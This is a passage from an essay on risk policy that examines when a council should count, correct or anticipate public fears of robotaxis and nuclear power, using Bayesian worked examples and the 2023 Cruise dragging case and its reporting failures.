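A more basic criticism is that fear wasn't the only reason for the shutdown. The accident had shown that at least one plant's tsunami defences were far too weak, and officials needed time to check the others. But Japan had about 50 usable reactors, so running them all through 2014 would have added at most about 200 reactor-years. At the world's historical rate of one meltdown per 1,900 reactor-years, the chance of another was about 10%. The shutdown would therefore have justified 4,600 deaths only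 if a meltdown would have killed more than 40,000 people, or about 9,000 if the true rate was five times higher. Closing the most exposed plants first and checking the rest in turn would probably have saved lives.

### What death counts leave out

Slovic accepts that laypeople are often mistaken about the facts, but thinks their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that death counts miss. In his example, a train wreck may kill many people without causing much alarm because people understand trains. A small accident in a poorly understood system can be far more alarming because it may be a sign of worse to come.

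Bayes' rule can show when such alarm is reasonable. The committee in the worked example was evenly split between p = 0.1% and p = 5%, so it expected 147.5 deaths a year from the new technology. Suppose a minor accident hurts nobody but is ten times as likely if p is 5% as if it is 0.1%. The committee should then raise its probability for the high value from 50% to 91%, which raises its estimate to about 248 deaths a year. If the committee had already known p from long experience, the same accident would not have changed its estimate.

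The calculation works only if the accident is more likely when the technology is dangerous. A crash in which a speeding driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light is almost no evidence about p, though it may be just as frightening on the news.

Consent is another part of this richer idea of risk. Sunstein replies that "involuntary" often means only that a risk is hard to avoid. Nobody forces people to fly, for instance, but they may have no other practical way to visit their families. Lack of consent also doesn't clearly separate driverless cars from human-driven ones, because pedestrians never agreed to share the street with robotaxis or with drunk drivers. It counts against driverless cars mainly where they create a danger that people didn't face before, or take away a choice they used to have.

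Fairness can matter even when very few deaths are involved. Bonnefon gives the example of bull bars, metal tubes on the front of a car that slightly protect its occupants but make it more dangerous to pedestrians. A 1996 study estimated that they caused two or three extra pedestrian deaths a year in the United Kingdom, and the European Union eventually banned them. But Bonnefon also asks why the present distribution of road deaths should be the standard, since nobody chose it for moral reasons. If robotaxis halved deaths among passengers and cut deaths among cyclists by a tenth, cyclists would make up a larger share of the dead, but they could not complain of being put at greater risk.

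Distrust may be the most important of these concerns for driverless cars. In a second study, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a machine of exactly average safety. The students found the machine's risk less acceptable, and the difference was associated with lower trust in it, not with stronger fear and dread. In a third study, though, fear and dread helped explain why people were less willing to ride. Distrust can be reasonable, since a passenger who hears that a car is as safe as the average driver usually has to take the company's word for it.

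### The Cruise accident

Cruise's conduct after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian on October 2, 2023 is a good test of whether distrust can contain information. A human driver had just knocked the woman into the path of the robotaxi, which braked but ran over her. It stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact and began pulling over with her still underneath. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

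In an injury count, this is one serious injury in a crash that a human driver started. But the crash also showed that the car could lose track of a person underneath it, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to correct the fault, whereas a human driver's mistake would not have led to corrective action for other drivers.

The public then learned that Cruise staff hadn't mentioned the dragging when they met regulators the day after the crash. The staff played a video of the crash, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some of the meetings. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24 and accused it of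 misrepresenting the safety of its technology. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

An omission like this matters beyond the one crash, because regulators depend on companies' reports for most of what they know. Suppose a company reports ten serious incidents, and a council thinks there is a 5% chance that the company conceals half of its incidents. The council should then expect 10.5 incidents. If it catches the company hiding an important fact and raises that chance to 80%, it should expect 18, so a single dishonest report raises the estimate more than several accidents would.

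In August 2023, state regulators let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid robotaxi services in San Francisco despite objections from city officials. The fire chief, for example, complained that the cars were getting in the way of fire crews. A count of deaths would not have captured the problems these officials raised, and one of the two companies soon proved unready.

But the objectors also opposed Waymo's expansion, and its later record is much better. Distrust of robotaxis in general was therefore a crude guide, because it meant treating the two companies alike when one had four times as many crashes per mile as the other. The case is also famous because the fears turned out to be justified, so we can't use it to estimate how often such fears are justified. It is a reason to give weight to distrust when people can point to something the operator has done, and to check other companies' reports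 without assuming that they are false too.

### Which fears to count, correct or anticipate

For each part of the public's fear, a council can ask whether people would still object if they knew the facts. The answer won't always be clear, but in many cases it will show whether that part of the fear is an error or a reason.

| Source of fear | How the council should treat it |
|---|---|
| New risk for people who get no benefit | Count it |
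| An operator that has hidden accidents | Count it, for that operator |
| An accident that may reveal a shared fault | Count it until someone finds the cause |
| Treating a 0.1% chance like a 5% chance | Correct it |
| Overrating one's own driving | Correct it, and expect fewer riders |
| Alarm at a crash that reveals nothing new | Anticipate it |

Dread of large disasters is harder to place. Part of it is concern about how many people might die, which is already in the 5,000p, so counting it again would be a mistake. But some residents may know all the numbers and still think that a death in a catastrophe is worse than a death in a separate accident, perhaps because a disaster can destroy a whole neighbourhood. The council can make that judgment explicit by giving each death in a catastrophe a weight k. The new technology is then preferable as long as

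20 + 5,000pk < 100

which means that k must be less than 1.6% divided by p. If p is 0.1%, residents would have to consider a death in a catastrophe 16 times as bad as an ordinary one before the council should keep the old technology. If p is 1%, anything above 1.6 times is enough. The council could ask residents what weight they would give, after telling them that at p = 1% keeping the old technology means 30 more expected deaths a year. Some might change their minds, and the council would learn how strongly the others feel.

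Shariff and colleagues tried to reduce people's overconfidence about their driving in an experiment and concluded that such biases are very hard to overcome. Koopman thinks the industry is wrong to expect education and familiarity to end the fear of self-driving cars, because a substantial part of it isn't a misunderstanding. A parent who worries that the cars will pass stopped school buses already knows that they crash less often. Repeating the crash rate doesn't address that worry, but comparing how often the cars and human drivers pass stopped buses might.

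Fear is unpleasant and has other consequences even when it is mistaken. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argue in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that events experts consider minor can have large social and economic effects because a hazard's effects also depend on psychology, institutions and culture. After a frightening robotaxi crash, people may go back to driving themselves, and some of them will die in ordinary accidents, as probably happened when people avoided flying after September 11.

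A council can prepare for this by deciding before any crash what would make it suspend a fleet. It could require the operator to hand over its full recordings within a day and let outside engineers determine whether other cars have the same fault. If other cars do, as at Cruise, they should stop running until the company has repaired them. If a speeding driver has hit a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the service can continue, and the council can publish the recordings and explain its decision.
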